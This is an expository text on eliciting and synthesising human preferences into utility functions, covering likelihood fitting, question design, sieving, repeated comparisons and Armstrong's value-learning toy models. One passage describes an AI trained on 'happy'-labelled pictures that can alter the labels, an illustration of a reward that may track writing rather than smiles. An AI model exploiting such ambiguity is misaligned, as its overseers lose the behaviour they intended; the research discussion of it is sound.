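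### Fitting many answers together

Analysts usually fit the model by maximum likelihood. The likelihood of a set of utilities is the probability that a person with those utilities would have given the observed answers. The analyst chooses the utilities with the highest likelihood.

Suppose Anna chooses the concert over the film three times out of four. If the utility gap between them is 0, the probability of her four answers is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.063. If the gap is 1.10, it is 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.105. If the gap is 2.20, it is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.073. The best estimate is 1.10, the gap at which the predicted probability of choosing the concert equals the 75% of occasions on which she chose it.

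With several pairs, the estimates from each pair may not fit together. Suppose Anna answers 20 questions about each pair of evenings:

| Pair | Her choices | Gap from this pair alone | Gap fitted to all 60 answers | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concert over film | 15 of 20 | 1.10 | 1.18 | 76.5% |
| Film over home | 16 of 20 | 1.39 | 1.48 | 81.5% |
| Concert over home | 19 of 20 | 2.94 | 2.66 | 93.5% |

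The first two gaps should add up to the third, but 1.10 plus 1.39 is only 2.49. Maximum likelihood adjusts all three gaps so that they do add up, though each then matches the answers for its pair a little less closely. Dividing the fitted utilities by 2.66 gives the concert a utility of 1 and the film 0.56.

Armstrong's rules for one-step hypotheticals forbid asking Anna the same question 20 times, but maximum likelihood doesn't need repeated questions, because any answer that involves a film helps to estimate that film's utility, whatever the other option is. The estimates can also be updated after each answer. Truong, Haupt and Koyejo (2025), in *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, point out that Elo ratings in chess work this way. After each game, the players' ratings move a small step towards a higher Bradley-Terry likelihood.

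### Breaking outcomes into attributes

Anna had only three ways to spend her evening. Most decisions involve far more outcomes, and nobody can answer questions about each. Analysts therefore describe outcomes by their attributes, such as a laptop's price, weight and speed. The simplest model is additive. It gives each attribute its own utility function and adds the results, multiplied by weights:

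u(laptop) = w₁ × u₁(price) + w₂ × u₂(weight) + w₃ × u₃(speed)

Each attribute's function runs from 0 at its worst level to 1 at its best, and the weights add up to 1. A laptop that has the best price but is the heaviest and slowest therefore has a utility of w₁, the weight on price, so the analyst can find w₁ with a standard gamble. Each weight depends on the range of levels the analyst considers. If all the laptops in a shop cost between $1,500 and $1,550, price will have a small weight even for a buyer who is short of money.

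The additive model is correct only if the value of each attribute doesn't depend on the others. Suppose Ben gives these utilities to four evenings:

| | With a friend | Alone |
|---|---|---|
| Concert | 1 | 0.7 |
| Film | 0.5 | 0 |

A friend's company adds 0.5 to Ben's utility for a film but only 0.3 to his utility for a concert, perhaps because he feels less alone in a crowd. An additive model that used 0.5 for company in both cases would give the concert with a friend a utility of 0.7 + 0.5 = 1.2, which is 0.2 too high.

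An analyst can test for such interactions with two gambles. The first gives Ben a fifty-fifty chance of a concert with a friend or a film alone. The second gives him a fifty-fifty chance of a concert alone or a film with a friend. Both offer the same chance of a concert and the same chance of company, so under an additive model he must find them equally good. But Ben's expected utility is 0.5 for the first and 0.6 for the second, so he prefers the second, which shows that the attributes interact.

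Interactions can be expensive to include. A laptop with five attributes and four levels of each can take 4⁵ = 1,024 forms. Once the analyst has fixed the zero and the unit, the models need this many numbers:

| Model | Numbers to estimate |
|---|---|
| Additive | 14 |
| Additive, plus interactions within one pair of attributes | 23 |
| Additive, plus interactions within all ten pairs | 104 |
| A separate utility for every laptop | 1,022 |

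Each interacting pair adds nine numbers, because each attribute has three levels besides its baseline and every combination of these levels needs its own correction. The second row is often a reasonable compromise if the analyst can find out which attributes interact. A model of this kind has generalized additive independence, which means that it adds up functions of small groups of attributes, and these groups may overlap.

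According to McGeachie's *The Local Geometry of Multiattribute Tradeoff Preferences* (2007), decision analysts traditionally identify the attributes, check which are independent, assess a utility function for each independent set with standard gambles and then find the weights. Because this can take a long time, McGeachie proposes building a function from whatever comparisons a person makes. In his example, a shopper prefers a $1,500 laptop with a 3 GHz processor to a $2,000 laptop with a 3.4 GHz processor, other things being equal. If utility changes at a steady rate with price and speed, the shopper values an extra 0.4 GHz at less than $500, and so an extra 1 GHz at less than $1,250.

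McGeachie's method also accepts statements about importance. If someone repainting a house says colour is five times as important as price, the method requires utility to rise five times as fast with improvements in colour as with improvements in price. The result depends on how the analyst measures an improvement in colour, which the homeowner may never have thought about.

Comparisons like the shopper's resemble Armstrong's partial preferences because both hold everything else equal. Neither shows whether a preference would be as strong in other circumstances. How much Ben wants company at a film doesn't reliably indicate how much he wants it at a concert, and an analyst who simply adds up his partial preferences will miss the difference.

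### Curves with no preset shape

Analysts often choose a formula for the utility of money in advance, such as a power of the amount. They then need to estimate only one or two numbers, but no values of those numbers will fit well if the person's utility curve has a different shape. Chen and Liu instead restrict only the curve's general shape, and estimate the curve and the size of the response error together from choices between gambles.

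The analyst starts with the logit formula and replaces each option's utility with the gamble's expected utility divided by σ. The utility curve affects the likelihood only through its values at the sums of money that appear in the gambles. If 50 different sums appear, the analyst needs only the curve's values at those 50 points and can join them with straight lines. The analyst sets the curve to 0 at the lowest sum and 1 at the highest, which leaves 48 values and σ to estimate.

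Chen and Liu impose three constraints on the utility curve. It must never fall, because people prefer more money to less. It must be concave, so that each extra dollar adds no more utility than the one before. Its slope must stay below a set limit, so that utility cannot jump.

Anna's answers show why constraints help. She gave $400 a utility of 0.6 and $1,000 a utility of 1. If we know only that her curve never falls, the utility of $700 could be anything from 0.6 to 1. If her curve is also concave, it lies on or above the straight line between those two points, so the utility of $700 is at least 0.8. The curve also cannot climb more steeply after $400 than it did between $100 and $400, which limits the utility of $700 to 0.95. Concavity therefore reduces the width of the range from 0.4 to 0.15 without another question.

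The curve and σ are hard to estimate together because the choice probabilities depend only on their ratio. Doubling both σ and every utility leaves all the probabilities the same. Chen and Liu therefore estimate the curve divided by σ. The top of the original curve is 1, so the top of the divided curve is 1/σ, which gives σ. Estimating the divided curve also makes the problem convex, so a computer can't get stuck on a solution that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall.

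If some permitted curve explains every answer, the likelihood keeps rising as σ shrinks towards zero, so Chen and Liu set a minimum for σ. If no permitted curve gives the chosen gambles a higher total expected utility than the rejected ones, the estimate of σ is infinite, and the method treats all the answers as random. An analyst who gets this result should ask whether the person was guessing or whether the constraints are wrong.

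Chen and Liu tested the method on a simulated decision-maker with a rising, concave utility curve for sums up to $100,000. In a typical question, the decision-maker chose between two gambles. The first gave a 40% chance of $88,200 and a 35% chance of $36,000, and the second gave a 5% chance of $52,800. The program generated up to 5,000 such questions about 50 sums of money, and Chen and Liu averaged the errors over 30 runs.

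When σ, the size of a person's response error, was estimated along with the curve, the estimation error shrank towards zero as the number of answers grew. When σ was fixed at 1 or 100 instead of its true value of 10, the estimation error hardly fell, however many answers were added. This is a good reason not to guess σ in advance.

To test the constraints, Chen and Liu compared the full method with versions that dropped the slope limit, then concavity as well, and finally all three. The error fell in every version, but faster with more constraints. They show this in a graph and call the improvement significant, but don't give a percentage. Dropping the slope limit made little difference because they had set it too high to matter.

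The simulated decision-maker was much noisier than a real person. Its utilities ran from 0 to 1 while σ was 10, so by the logit formula it would choose a sure $100,000 over nothing only 52.5% of the time. Asked that question twice, it would give the same answer 50.1% of the time. In a separate test of question design, with 200 sums of money and 1,000 well-varied questions, the largest error in the divided curve still averaged 0.154, although the true divided curve runs only from 0 to 0.1. Part of this error may come from the estimate of σ rather than the curve's shape, since the measure combines the two.

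Real answers carry more information than simulated ones, so a real person should need to answer fewer questions for the same accuracy. But constraints help most when the answers carry little information, so they may improve the estimate less for a real person than they did in the simulation.

The simulated curve also met all the constraints, and the simulated answers followed the assumed choice model exactly. A real person might enjoy risk over part of the range, as someone who buys both lottery tickets and insurance might. A concave estimate would hide that part of the curve, and more answers would not correct the error.

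### Keeping every function that fits

Maximum likelihood usually gives one best function, even when many others also fit the answers. An analyst can instead keep every function that fits. After Anna's three constraints and two standard gambles, the utility of $700 could be anything from 0.8 to 0.95. A 75% chance of $1,000 has a utility of 0.75, so every remaining function predicts that she would prefer a sure $700. If the chance is 90%, some remaining functions predict that she would prefer the gamble and others the sure $700, so her answers so far do not settle which she would choose.

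Each new answer rules out some utility functions. Suppose u($1,000) is set to 1, and Anna chooses a coin toss between $100 and $1,000 over a sure $400. Then 0.5 × u($100) + 0.5 must be greater than u($400). This is a linear inequality, so on a graph of the two unknown utilities it rules out everything on one side of a straight line. After many answers, the remaining functions form a region with straight edges, or flat faces when there are more unknowns, called a polyhedron. A well-chosen question removes a large part of this region whatever the person answers.

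*Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* (2026) starts with such a region and assumes that it contains the true function and that the person makes no response errors. The second assumption is a serious weakness with real people. If Anna makes one careless choice, she may remove her true function from the region, and no later answer can restore it. Her later answers may contradict the mistake and leave no functions in the region, but the analyst would still have to work out which answer was wrong.

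An analyst who needs one function can still choose it from the set. In *A Robo-Advisor System*, Chen and Liu (2024) designed pessimistic, optimistic and neutral methods for estimating a utility function from pairwise choices, and used the result to recommend investments. A cautious analyst may prefer to keep the whole set and judge each action by its worst result across those functions.

The two approaches can also be combined. Chen and Liu (2026) suggest keeping every function whose likelihood is close to the maximum, but leave this for later research. A careless answer would then make the true function less likely without removing it.

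Anna's choices between the concert and the film show how such a set shrinks with more data. When she had chosen the concert three times out of four, the likelihood of a zero gap was 59% of the maximum, so the analyst could not rule out that she had no preference. If she had chosen the concert 30 times out of 40, the figure would be about 0.5%. The best estimate of the gap is 1.10 in both cases, so reporting it without the set would hide how much more precise the second estimate is.

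The range of possible utilities here reflects what the analyst does not know, and more answers will narrow it. The intervals that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss instead represent a person who has no settled preference between two options. That person's choices may split evenly, just like those of someone who finds the options equally good, and the logit formula would then give a utility gap of zero for both people. To tell them apart, the analyst would have to improve one option slightly and ask again.

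## How many questions does it take?

Suppose an analyst has only Anna's answers to work with. Ten questions with two possible answers each allow at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different sets of answers, so the analyst can distinguish at most 1,024 utility functions. Each further question at most doubles that number. The number of questions Anna must answer therefore depends mainly on how many functions the analyst is willing to rule out beforehand.

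### The fewest answers that could be enough

Suppose each outcome has 20 attributes, and the analyst assumes only that Anna's utility never falls when an attribute improves. This assumption doesn't determine how she ranks outcomes that are good on exactly half of the attributes and bad on the rest, because each is worse than any other on at least one attribute. There are 184,756 such outcomes. If Anna likes only one of them and finds the others equally bad, she will answer "equal" to every comparison that leaves it out. In the worst case, the analyst needs more than 92,000 comparisons to find the one she likes.

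In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) consider two people who each like some outcomes of this kind. The best outcome is one that both like. They prove that finding it can take a number of bits that grows exponentially with d, where one bit is the information in a yes-or-no answer.

Real preferences are more regular than this, but the analyst has to assume some of that regularity in advance. Analysts usually assume a linear function, an additive model in which utility changes at a constant rate with each attribute's score. For this case, Zilberstein and colleagues prove that the number of answers must grow at least in proportion to d × log(1/ε), where ε is the largest error the analyst will accept in the utility of any outcome.

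The logarithm comes from counting possibilities. The d weights add up to 1, so the analyst has to find only d − 1 of them. Halving the error in each one multiplies the number of possibilities to distinguish by 2 to the power d − 1, which takes at least d − 1 more yes-or-no answers.

| Attributes | Outcomes good on exactly half of them | Extra yes-or-no answers needed to halve the error of a linear function |
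|---|---|---|
| 6 | 20 | 5 |
| 10 | 252 | 9 |
| 20 | 184,756 | 19 |
| 40 | 137,846,528,820 | 39 |

It is therefore feasible to estimate a linear utility function, but not an unrestricted one. Even a linear function of 100 attributes needs at least 99 more answers each time the error is halved. Collecting 99 answers would take almost two years at Armstrong's suggested pace of one question a week.

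### How an answer narrows the possibilities

Anna is choosing a laptop, and the analyst scores each option from 0 to 1 on price, battery life and speed. Her weights on these three attributes add up to 1, so every possible set of weights is a point in a triangle. At each corner, one attribute has all the weight. Suppose her true weights are 0.15 for price, 0.55 for battery life and 0.30 for speed.

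The analyst first asks Anna to choose between a laptop with the best battery but the worst price and speed, and another with the best price but the worst battery and speed. She takes the first, so her weight on battery life is greater than her weight on price. The weights that remain possible lie on one side of the line where those two weights are equal.

| Laptops offered | Anna's choice | What it shows | Share of the triangle left |
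|---|---|---|---|
| Best battery only, or best price only | Battery | Battery weight exceeds price weight | 1/2 |
| Best battery only, or best price and speed | Battery | Battery weight exceeds 0.5 | 1/4 |
| Best speed only, or best price only | Speed | Speed weight exceeds price weight | 1/8 |

Each question halves the area because the analyst chose it after seeing the previous answer. If the second question had been a choice between the best battery and the best speed, Anna would still have chosen the battery, but a third of the triangle would have remained instead of a quarter.

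With more attributes, the region is a polyhedron in d − 1 dimensions. A small volume doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate, since the remaining region can be long and thin. Anna's three answers removed seven-eighths of the area, but the distance between the region's two furthest points only halved.

### Choosing the next question

An analyst learns little from a question if the answer is predictable. In the logit model, the information in an answer is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance that the person picks the first option. This product is 0.25 when p is 50% and about 0.01 when p is 99%, so one question at 50% gives as much information as about 25 questions at 99%.

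*Machine Learning from Human Preferences* recommends questions whose answer is uncertain to the analyst but clear to the person. If the analyst thinks Anna equally likely to favour either of two laptops and expects her to name her favourite correctly 95% of the time, her answer gives about 0.71 bits of information. A choice between two identical laptops would be just as hard to predict, but it would reveal nothing about her preferences.

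Cutting-plane methods choose balanced questions geometrically. In the version that Zilberstein and colleagues use, the analyst repeats these steps:

1. Find a central point in the region of weights that fit the answers so far. They use the analytic centre, which maximises the product of the distances to the region's walls.
2. Find the direction in which the weights around that point are most uncertain.
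3. Construct two options that differ along this direction and that a person with the central weights would find equally good.
4. Ask the person to choose, and remove the weights that don't fit the answer.
5. Stop when no two remaining points are further apart than the acceptable error.

Before the first question, the central point gives every attribute the same weight. When the process stops, the analyst knows how large the error can be, provided the answers were correct. But the process is not guaranteed to stop within a given number of questions, because successive cuts may be almost parallel, shortening the region in one direction and leaving it long in another.

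*Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* offers such a guarantee. The analyst finds the smallest ball that encloses the region and makes d − 1 cuts through its centre, each at right angles to the others. With six attributes, every round of five questions shrinks the ball's radius by at least 10.6%, and bringing the error below 0.05 takes at most 165 questions. The guarantee requires the analyst to complete all five cuts in each round, even when another cut in one direction would be more useful.

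The same proof shows why weak preferences take more questions. Suppose Anna slightly prefers one laptop colour, silver or black, and the analyst wants to know which. The remaining region must shrink until every point in it gives the same answer, which takes more questions when her true weight on colour is close to zero. With six attributes, making the smallest weight ten times smaller adds about 100 questions to the guaranteed maximum. An analyst may reasonably skip these questions, since a mistake about an attribute that hardly matters to Anna will seldom lead to a much worse choice for her.

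Adaptive questions also become harder to answer. As the region shrinks, the analyst offers pairs that the person finds closer and closer to equal, and response errors are most common on such pairs. One remedy is to accept "I can't decide" as an answer. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) reports that this made learning much faster in simplified simulations, even when the answer didn't distinguish between finding two options equally good and being torn between them. Forcing a choice when the person can't decide can distort the estimate.

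### Stopping once the choice is clear

If Anna only wants to buy a laptop, the analyst doesn't need to know her weights exactly. Minimax regret is a rule for choosing an option while the weights are uncertain. For each option, the analyst works out the most utility Anna could lose by taking it instead of the best one, over all the weights that fit her answers. The analyst then recommends the option with the smallest maximum loss.

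After Anna's three answers, the remaining weights form a small triangle. The largest regret always occurs at a corner, so the analyst needs to check only three sets of weights. The numbers in brackets are for price, battery life and speed, in that order.

| Laptop and its scores | Utility with weights (0, 1, 0) | Utility with weights (0, 0.5, 0.5) | Utility with weights (0.25, 0.5, 0.25) | Largest regret |
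|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-lasting (0.2, 1, 0.1) | 1.000 | 0.550 | 0.575 | 0.20 |
| Balanced (0.4, 0.9, 0.5) | 0.900 | 0.700 | 0.675 | 0.10 |
| Fast (0.2, 0.5, 1) | 0.500 | 0.750 | 0.550 | 0.50 |

The balanced laptop has the smallest worst-case regret, 0.10, which is how much better the long-lasting laptop would be if Anna cared only about battery life. A natural next question is which of these two she prefers. With her true weights, she picks the balanced one, which reduces its worst-case regret to 0.05. After four questions, she can buy it knowing the most she could lose, although her weight on battery life could still be anything from 0.5 to 0.8.

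*Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support* (2026) also looks for the best option rather than the whole function. After every answer, the analyst re-ranks the options and asks about the first pair in the new order that the person hasn't compared. In simulations, re-ranking helped most when there were many options and few questions. Stopping early also saved many questions, provided the model's uncertainty estimates were reasonably accurate.

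The saving disappears if the analyst wants to use the estimate again. When a fourth laptop goes on sale, the old limit on regret no longer holds, and Anna may have to answer more questions. Armstrong's proposal needs a function that also covers choices nobody has listed yet. Zilberstein and colleagues show that minimax regret can also be used to estimate such a function, if the analyst considers every possible combination of scores rather than a fixed list. In their set-up, the largest regret equals half the square of the largest error in the weights. To limit that error to 0.05, the analyst must reduce the largest regret to 0.00125.

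### Sieving

Iterative sieving finds the weights by elimination, with a limit on the expected number of questions. It relies on the fact that, among all imaginary laptops whose squared scores add up to 1, Anna's favourite is the one whose scores are proportional to her weights. Finding that laptop therefore reveals the weights.

The analyst starts with a grid of imaginary laptops fine enough that one of them must be close to Anna's favourite. For six attributes and an error of 0.05, the grid contains millions of laptops. The analyst draws a small random sample and has Anna rank it through pairwise comparisons. Her ranking lets the analyst reject many laptops she has never seen. For example, if she would pay $100 for two more hours of battery life, a linear function implies that she would pay $200 for four. On average, each round removes at least half of the remaining laptops. The analyst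 repeats this until only a few are left, and Anna compares those directly.

If the answers contain no errors, the expected number of questions grows no faster than d² × log²(1/ε) times a slowly growing factor. This bound is well above the minimum of d × log(1/ε), but it holds for any set of weights.

Mistakes can grow as the analyst reasons from one answer to another. Suppose Anna would pay only $95 for the two hours but accepted the $100 laptop because the difference seemed trivial. When the analyst scales her answer to twenty hours, the mistake grows from $5 to $50. Zilberstein and colleagues suggest limiting how far the analyst may scale and combine answers. This keeps the damage proportional to the response error, but the analyst can then reject fewer laptops in each round, and the original limit on the number of questions may no longer hold.

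They also propose a hybrid method that starts with a fixed number of cutting-plane questions. These quickly rule out most of the possible weights, so the analyst can discard much of the grid before sieving. The hybrid keeps sieving's guarantee, apart from the fixed number of questions at the start.

### What the simulations found

Zilberstein and colleagues compared these methods on simulated people with linear utility functions over six attributes. For each level of accuracy, they drew 20 sets of weights at random and allowed up to 250 questions. They measured the error as the distance between the true and estimated weights, after scaling each set so that the squares of its weights added up to 1.

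When the simulated people made no mistakes, 250 random questions were not enough to reach the required accuracy. Sieving needed more than 100 questions at the stricter accuracy levels, while cutting planes needed up to about 50. The hybrid needed fewer than cutting planes, sieving or minimax regret. Only attribute-wise binary search, which Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik proposed in 2024, needed a similar number, and it is close to the theoretical minimum. Binary search finds a number by repeatedly halving its possible range, so ten correct answers are enough to locate a single weight to within a thousandth of that range.

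Response errors changed the ranking of the methods. The researchers added a random amount of up to 0.1 in either direction to one option's utility before each choice, so the simulated people sometimes picked the worse of two similar options. Binary search's error grew the most. The hybrid's error was 30% smaller, which is a good reason to prefer it even though the two methods needed almost the same number of questions without noise.

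None of the methods did well at the highest noise level. The hybrid and cutting planes had errors below 0.35, but the target was 0.05. An error of 0.35 means the estimated weights point about 20 degrees away from the true ones. The simulated mistakes were also mild, because they could reverse a choice only when the two options' utilities differed by 0.1 or less. A real person who misreads a question can choose a much worse option.

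The simulations give a realistic idea of the number of questions, since the hybrid needed about 40 on average when the researchers later tried it with real participants. But those 40 questions were enough to estimate only six weights, with the attributes already chosen and the function assumed to be linear.

### Questions about a curve

Anna's utility for money is a curve, so the analyst has to find its height at many points. Chen, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Maximum Utility Split Method for Utility Preference Elicitation*, propose asking about the sum of money whose utility is most uncertain. The analyst works out the highest and lowest curves that fit the answers so far and finds the sum at which they are furthest apart. The next question is a standard gamble on that sum, with the probability chosen so that her answer halves the gap.

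Their example, restated for sums up to $1,000, shows the advantage. The analyst assumes that an investor's curve never falls, is concave and is nowhere more than ten times as steep as a straight line from $0 to $1,000. Before the first question, the utility of $100 could be anything from 0.1 to 1, and no other sum has a wider range. The analyst therefore offers a sure $100 or a 55% chance of $1,000. If the investor takes the $100, its utility must be at least 0.55. Because the curve is concave, the answer also raises the minimum possible utility of every other sum between $0 and $1,000. For $500, it rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

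An older method picks the sum at random. Suppose it picks $700, whose utility must be between 0.7 and 1. The analyst offers a choice between a sure $700 and an 85% chance of $1,000, and the investor takes the $700. This answer removes a sixth of the area between the highest and lowest curves, while the question about $100 removed half.

Chen and colleagues prove that their method eventually finds the true curve if the person makes no mistakes, but the guaranteed progress is very slow. Guaranteeing an error below 0.05 at every sum takes about 10,400 questions in this example. In their simulations, the method narrowed the range much faster than the older methods did, so this figure is a poor guide to how many questions an analyst would need in practice. Curves are still harder to estimate than weights, because halving the error more than doubles the guaranteed number of questions for a curve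 but only adds a fixed number for a linear function.

The coordinate-wise method can also estimate a curve by treating it as a chain of straight pieces and finding how much utility each piece adds. Its guarantee depends on gambles that produce exactly the right cut. For a curve with ten pieces, each question may involve two gambles over the same eleven sums of money, with different probabilities. A person would find this much harder than choosing between $100 and a single gamble, so a method that needs fewer questions may still require more effort and lead to more mistakes.

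### Why asking once is not enough

Even an unlimited number of answers can give the wrong ranking if the person's preferences vary with the situation and the analyst asks only once in each. Suppose Anna often chooses between two cafés, A and B. She is with friends a third of the time, and then A is better by 1. When she is alone, B is better by 0.4. Her answers follow the logit formula with σ = 0.2 (β = 1/σ = 5).

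| Occasion | Share of occasions | Utility gap (A minus B) | Chance that she picks A |
|---|---|---|---|
| With friends | 1/3 | +1 | 99.3% |
| Alone | 2/3 | −0.4 | 11.9% |
| Average | | +0.07 | 41.1% |

Café A has the higher average utility, but Anna chooses it in only 41% of the comparisons. The gap is two and a half times as large when A is better as when B is better, but a single choice barely reflects this, because she picks the better café 99% of the time when it is A and 88% of the time when it is B. An analyst who ignores the occasion and fits one gap to all the answers will conclude that B is better by 0.07. More answers of the same kind will only make the analyst more confident of this.

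An analyst who knows which occasions are alike can estimate a separate gap for each kind and then average the gaps. This is harder when every situation is different, because Anna then has to make the same choice several times in each one.

Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, worked out how many repetitions this takes. They study rankings of AI models by average utility across people and tasks, treating each combination of a person and a task as a separate context. They credit *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025), by Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, with showing that one comparison per person can be too few, however many people take part. Many real datasets have only slightly more than that. LM Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two AI models, had collected 240,000 votes from 90,000 users by January 2024,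 an average of fewer than three per user.

Aiyer and Shao prove that the number of repetitions needed in each context grows with log(1/Δ), where Δ is the smallest difference in average utility that the analyst must rank correctly. With one answer per context, the analyst can learn only the average chance that A wins. With two, the analyst can also learn how much that chance varies between contexts, and each further repetition reveals a little more about the distribution of that chance. The average utility gap depends on the whole distribution, but the part of the gap that the answers don't reveal shrinks by a roughly constant factor with each repetition.

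The number of repetitions required also depends on how the analyst combines the answers. If the analyst estimates the gap in each context, limits each estimate to the range from −1 to 1, and takes the average, the number grows with 1/Δ² instead of log(1/Δ). When the true gap is 1, chance can push the limited estimate down but not up, so the average comes out too low.

One of the better methods replaces the logarithm in the usual logit estimate with sums of fractions. If A wins w out of k times, the method estimates the gap as (H_w − H_(k−w))/β, where H_n = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. With three wins out of three and β = 5, this gives 1.83/5 = 0.37, whereas the logit estimate is infinite.

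A logarithmic bound can still mean many repetitions. In the café example, this estimate puts A ahead on average only if Anna answers at least 39 times on each occasion. This is partly because she is so reliable. When someone picks the better option 99% of the time, the analyst needs many answers to tell a large gap from a very large one.

Aiyer and Shao reduce the average number of answers needed per context by varying the number of repetitions at random. Most contexts need only one or two answers, a few need many, and the analyst gives the later answers extra weight to compensate. One set of simulations averaged between 1 and 2.24 answers per context. But the number of contexts still grows with 1/Δ², which is manageable for a website with many users but much harder for an analyst with one person to question.

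Their theorem concerns averages over people and tasks, and assumes that β is known and repeated answers are independent. Anna might remember her first answer and repeat it, in which case the analyst would learn little more from 39 answers than from one. Since Armstrong's rules forbid such repetition anyway, it may be better to ask a single person questions that directly reveal the size of the gap, such as choices between lotteries.

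## How do conflicting partial preferences become one function?

After the questioning, the analyst has a long list of a person's partial preferences, each with a weight. Some entries express nearly the same preference in different words, others conflict, and the list leaves out most situations that could arise. The analyst has to synthesize this list into one utility function.

### Extending preferences to new cases

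The analyst first groups preferences about the same thing. For Armstrong's sorting robot, machine learning averages the weights from differently worded questions into one. It also discards the robot's faint preferences for one floor tile over another as unimportant. In *Full toy model for preference learning*, Armstrong admits that he invented these tile preferences as noise and assumed that the software would recognise them as such. A real person's faint preferences may be genuine, and the example doesn't test whether software could distinguish them from noise.

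A person's meta-preferences can help the analyst group their partial preferences. Someone who says "I would like to be free of bias" has some idea of what a bias is, and the analyst can use that idea to group the preferences that may be biased.

The analyst then extends each group to new situations. Armstrong does this with a "web of connotations", the other concepts that usually go along with a given one. For someone who prefers "natural" products, the word may go with "healthy", "traditional" and "non-polluting". In a very different future, people may no longer be able to say which products are natural, but the analyst could still extend the preference by asking which are healthy.

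The robot's three options for the purple cube show how much freedom this leaves. If the robot ignores the cube, it needs a sharp boundary between a slightly purple red cube and a slightly red purple one. If it uses partial credit, an object that is 60% a red cube earns 60% of the reward, so it needs no boundary. If it uses the extra bins, the room's four bins form a scale from red cubes to blue eggs, with purple cubes and purple eggs in between.

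The next object is a purple icosahedron, a solid with twenty flat faces. Colour is the robot's strongest connotation, but this purple is exactly halfway between red and blue, so the robot can't classify the object by colour. It uses the next strongest connotation, the sharpness of the edges, and treats the object as closer to a cube. A robot that relied more on overall roundness could treat it as closer to an egg.

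Armstrong also imagines that bizarre objects start to arrive, some of them alive or glowing, and that the robot can press a button to stop them. A robot that cares only about what goes into the bins gains nothing by pressing it, since it can leave the objects alone. But if the robot also dislikes letting cubes leave the room, it may lose utility whenever a strange object that counts as a cube leaves. A cautious robot would then give up some utility to avoid having to decide whether the strange objects are cubes.

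In his later work on concept extrapolation, Armstrong treats the choice between extensions as something to test. In the AXRP interview, he describes an AI system that learns from pictures of smiling people with the word "happy" written on them and unsmiling people with the word "sad". The system then becomes able to change the words. Its training rewards could have been for the smiles or for the writing, and the original pictures don't show which. Armstrong and his colleagues published a benchmark in which the system must detect that the two features no longer occur together and produce several candidate rewards, which a person can then choose between.

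Sometimes a concept has only one sensible extension to a new case. For example, a car in a new colour is still a car. At other times it has several, as when the old idea of temperature led both to a quantity in physics and to the study of how warm people feel. Armstrong says no theory guarantees that human values can be extended safely, and none rules it out.

One reader of his proposal thought he had greatly underestimated the difficulty. The reader valued positive conscious experiences but had no idea how to tell whether an arbitrary physical system contained a mind having one. This is an unsolved philosophical problem, so no standard machine-learning method could extend the preference to such systems. The reader suggested studying how people reason when they do philosophy so that an AI system might learn to do the same.

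Armstrong replied that the problem belongs to an earlier stage, in which the analyst works out what the symbols in a person's mental model refer to. He agreed that machine learning cannot yet do this. Assigning the problem to an earlier stage doesn't make it easier, since the synthesis still needs an answer before it can assign a utility to a world full of strange minds. Producing several candidates, as in the benchmark, doesn't help much either if the person cannot choose between them.

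### Adding preferences and fitting them

Suppose Carla prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and apples to cherries. She also prefers bananas to dates and bananas to elderberries. All five preferences have a weight of 1.

The obvious method gives the preferred fruit half a point and the other fruit minus half a point for each preference, then adds up the points. Armstrong used this method at first but rejected it in *Toy model piece 5 combining partial preferences*. The table compares its results to those of his replacement, with bananas set to zero in the second case.

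| Fruit | Adding up points | Armstrong's replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Apples | 1 | 0.67 |
| Bananas | 1 | 0 |
| Cherries | −1 | −0.67 |
| Dates | −0.5 | −1 |
| Elderberries | −0.5 | −1 |

Apples and bananas tie under addition because bananas win more comparisons. If Carla also preferred bananas to figs, bananas would overtake apples. A fruit's score therefore depends partly on how often the analyst asked about it. The analyst could ask Carla to compare apples with dates, but she may have no separate view of that pair and may just infer her answer from preferring apples to bananas and bananas to dates.

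Addition also exaggerates the gap between apples and cherries. Preferring apples to bananas and bananas to cherries already puts apples 1 point above cherries. Adding the direct preference for apples over cherries increases the gap to 2 without changing the order. If anything, the direct comparison is evidence of a smaller gap, since its weight is only 1.

In Armstrong's replacement, the weight of a preference is the gap it would produce if it were the only one. When several preferences imply gaps that cannot all hold at once, the analyst chooses the utility function U that comes closest overall, by minimising

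Σ wᵢ × (wᵢ − (U(Hᵢ) − U(Gᵢ)))²

where wᵢ is the weight of the preference for Hᵢ over Gᵢ, and Σ means adding up over all the preferences. If one preference ranks many outcomes, the analyst averages its squared errors over the pairs, so that a long ranking doesn't count for more than a short one. Armstrong calls the total "energy". Each preference behaves like a spring with a natural length of wᵢ, and the outcomes come to rest where the springs are least stretched or squashed.

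For apples, bananas and cherries, let x be the gap between apples and bananas and y the gap between bananas and cherries. The gap between apples and cherries is then x + y, and the analyst minimises

(1 − x)² + (1 − y)² + (1 − x − y)²

At the minimum, the slopes with respect to x and y are both zero, which gives 2x + y = 2 and x + 2y = 2. The solution is x = y = 2/3, so apples are 4/3 above cherries. This is a compromise between the gap of 1 from the direct comparison and the gap of 2 from adding the two comparisons with bananas. Maximum likelihood adjusted Anna's three gaps in a similar way, but it used how often she chose each option, while Armstrong uses how strongly a person prefers it.

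Dates and elderberries each appear in only one comparison, so they end up exactly 1 below bananas. They are now below cherries, but addition put them above. Carla never compared these fruits with cherries, so the analyst's choice of method determined the order.

The same approach handles circular preferences. Armstrong imagines someone who thinks that Australia's cities get nicer as you go clockwise along the coast. If all these preferences have the same weight, the best fit gives every city the same utility. If the weights differ, the best fit usually overrides the weakest preference. Suppose a person prefers A to B with weight 3, B to C with weight 2 and C to A with weight 1. The best fit puts A 1.91 above B and B 0.36 above C. This reverses the preference for C over A, so someone who followed the resulting function could not be used as a money pump.

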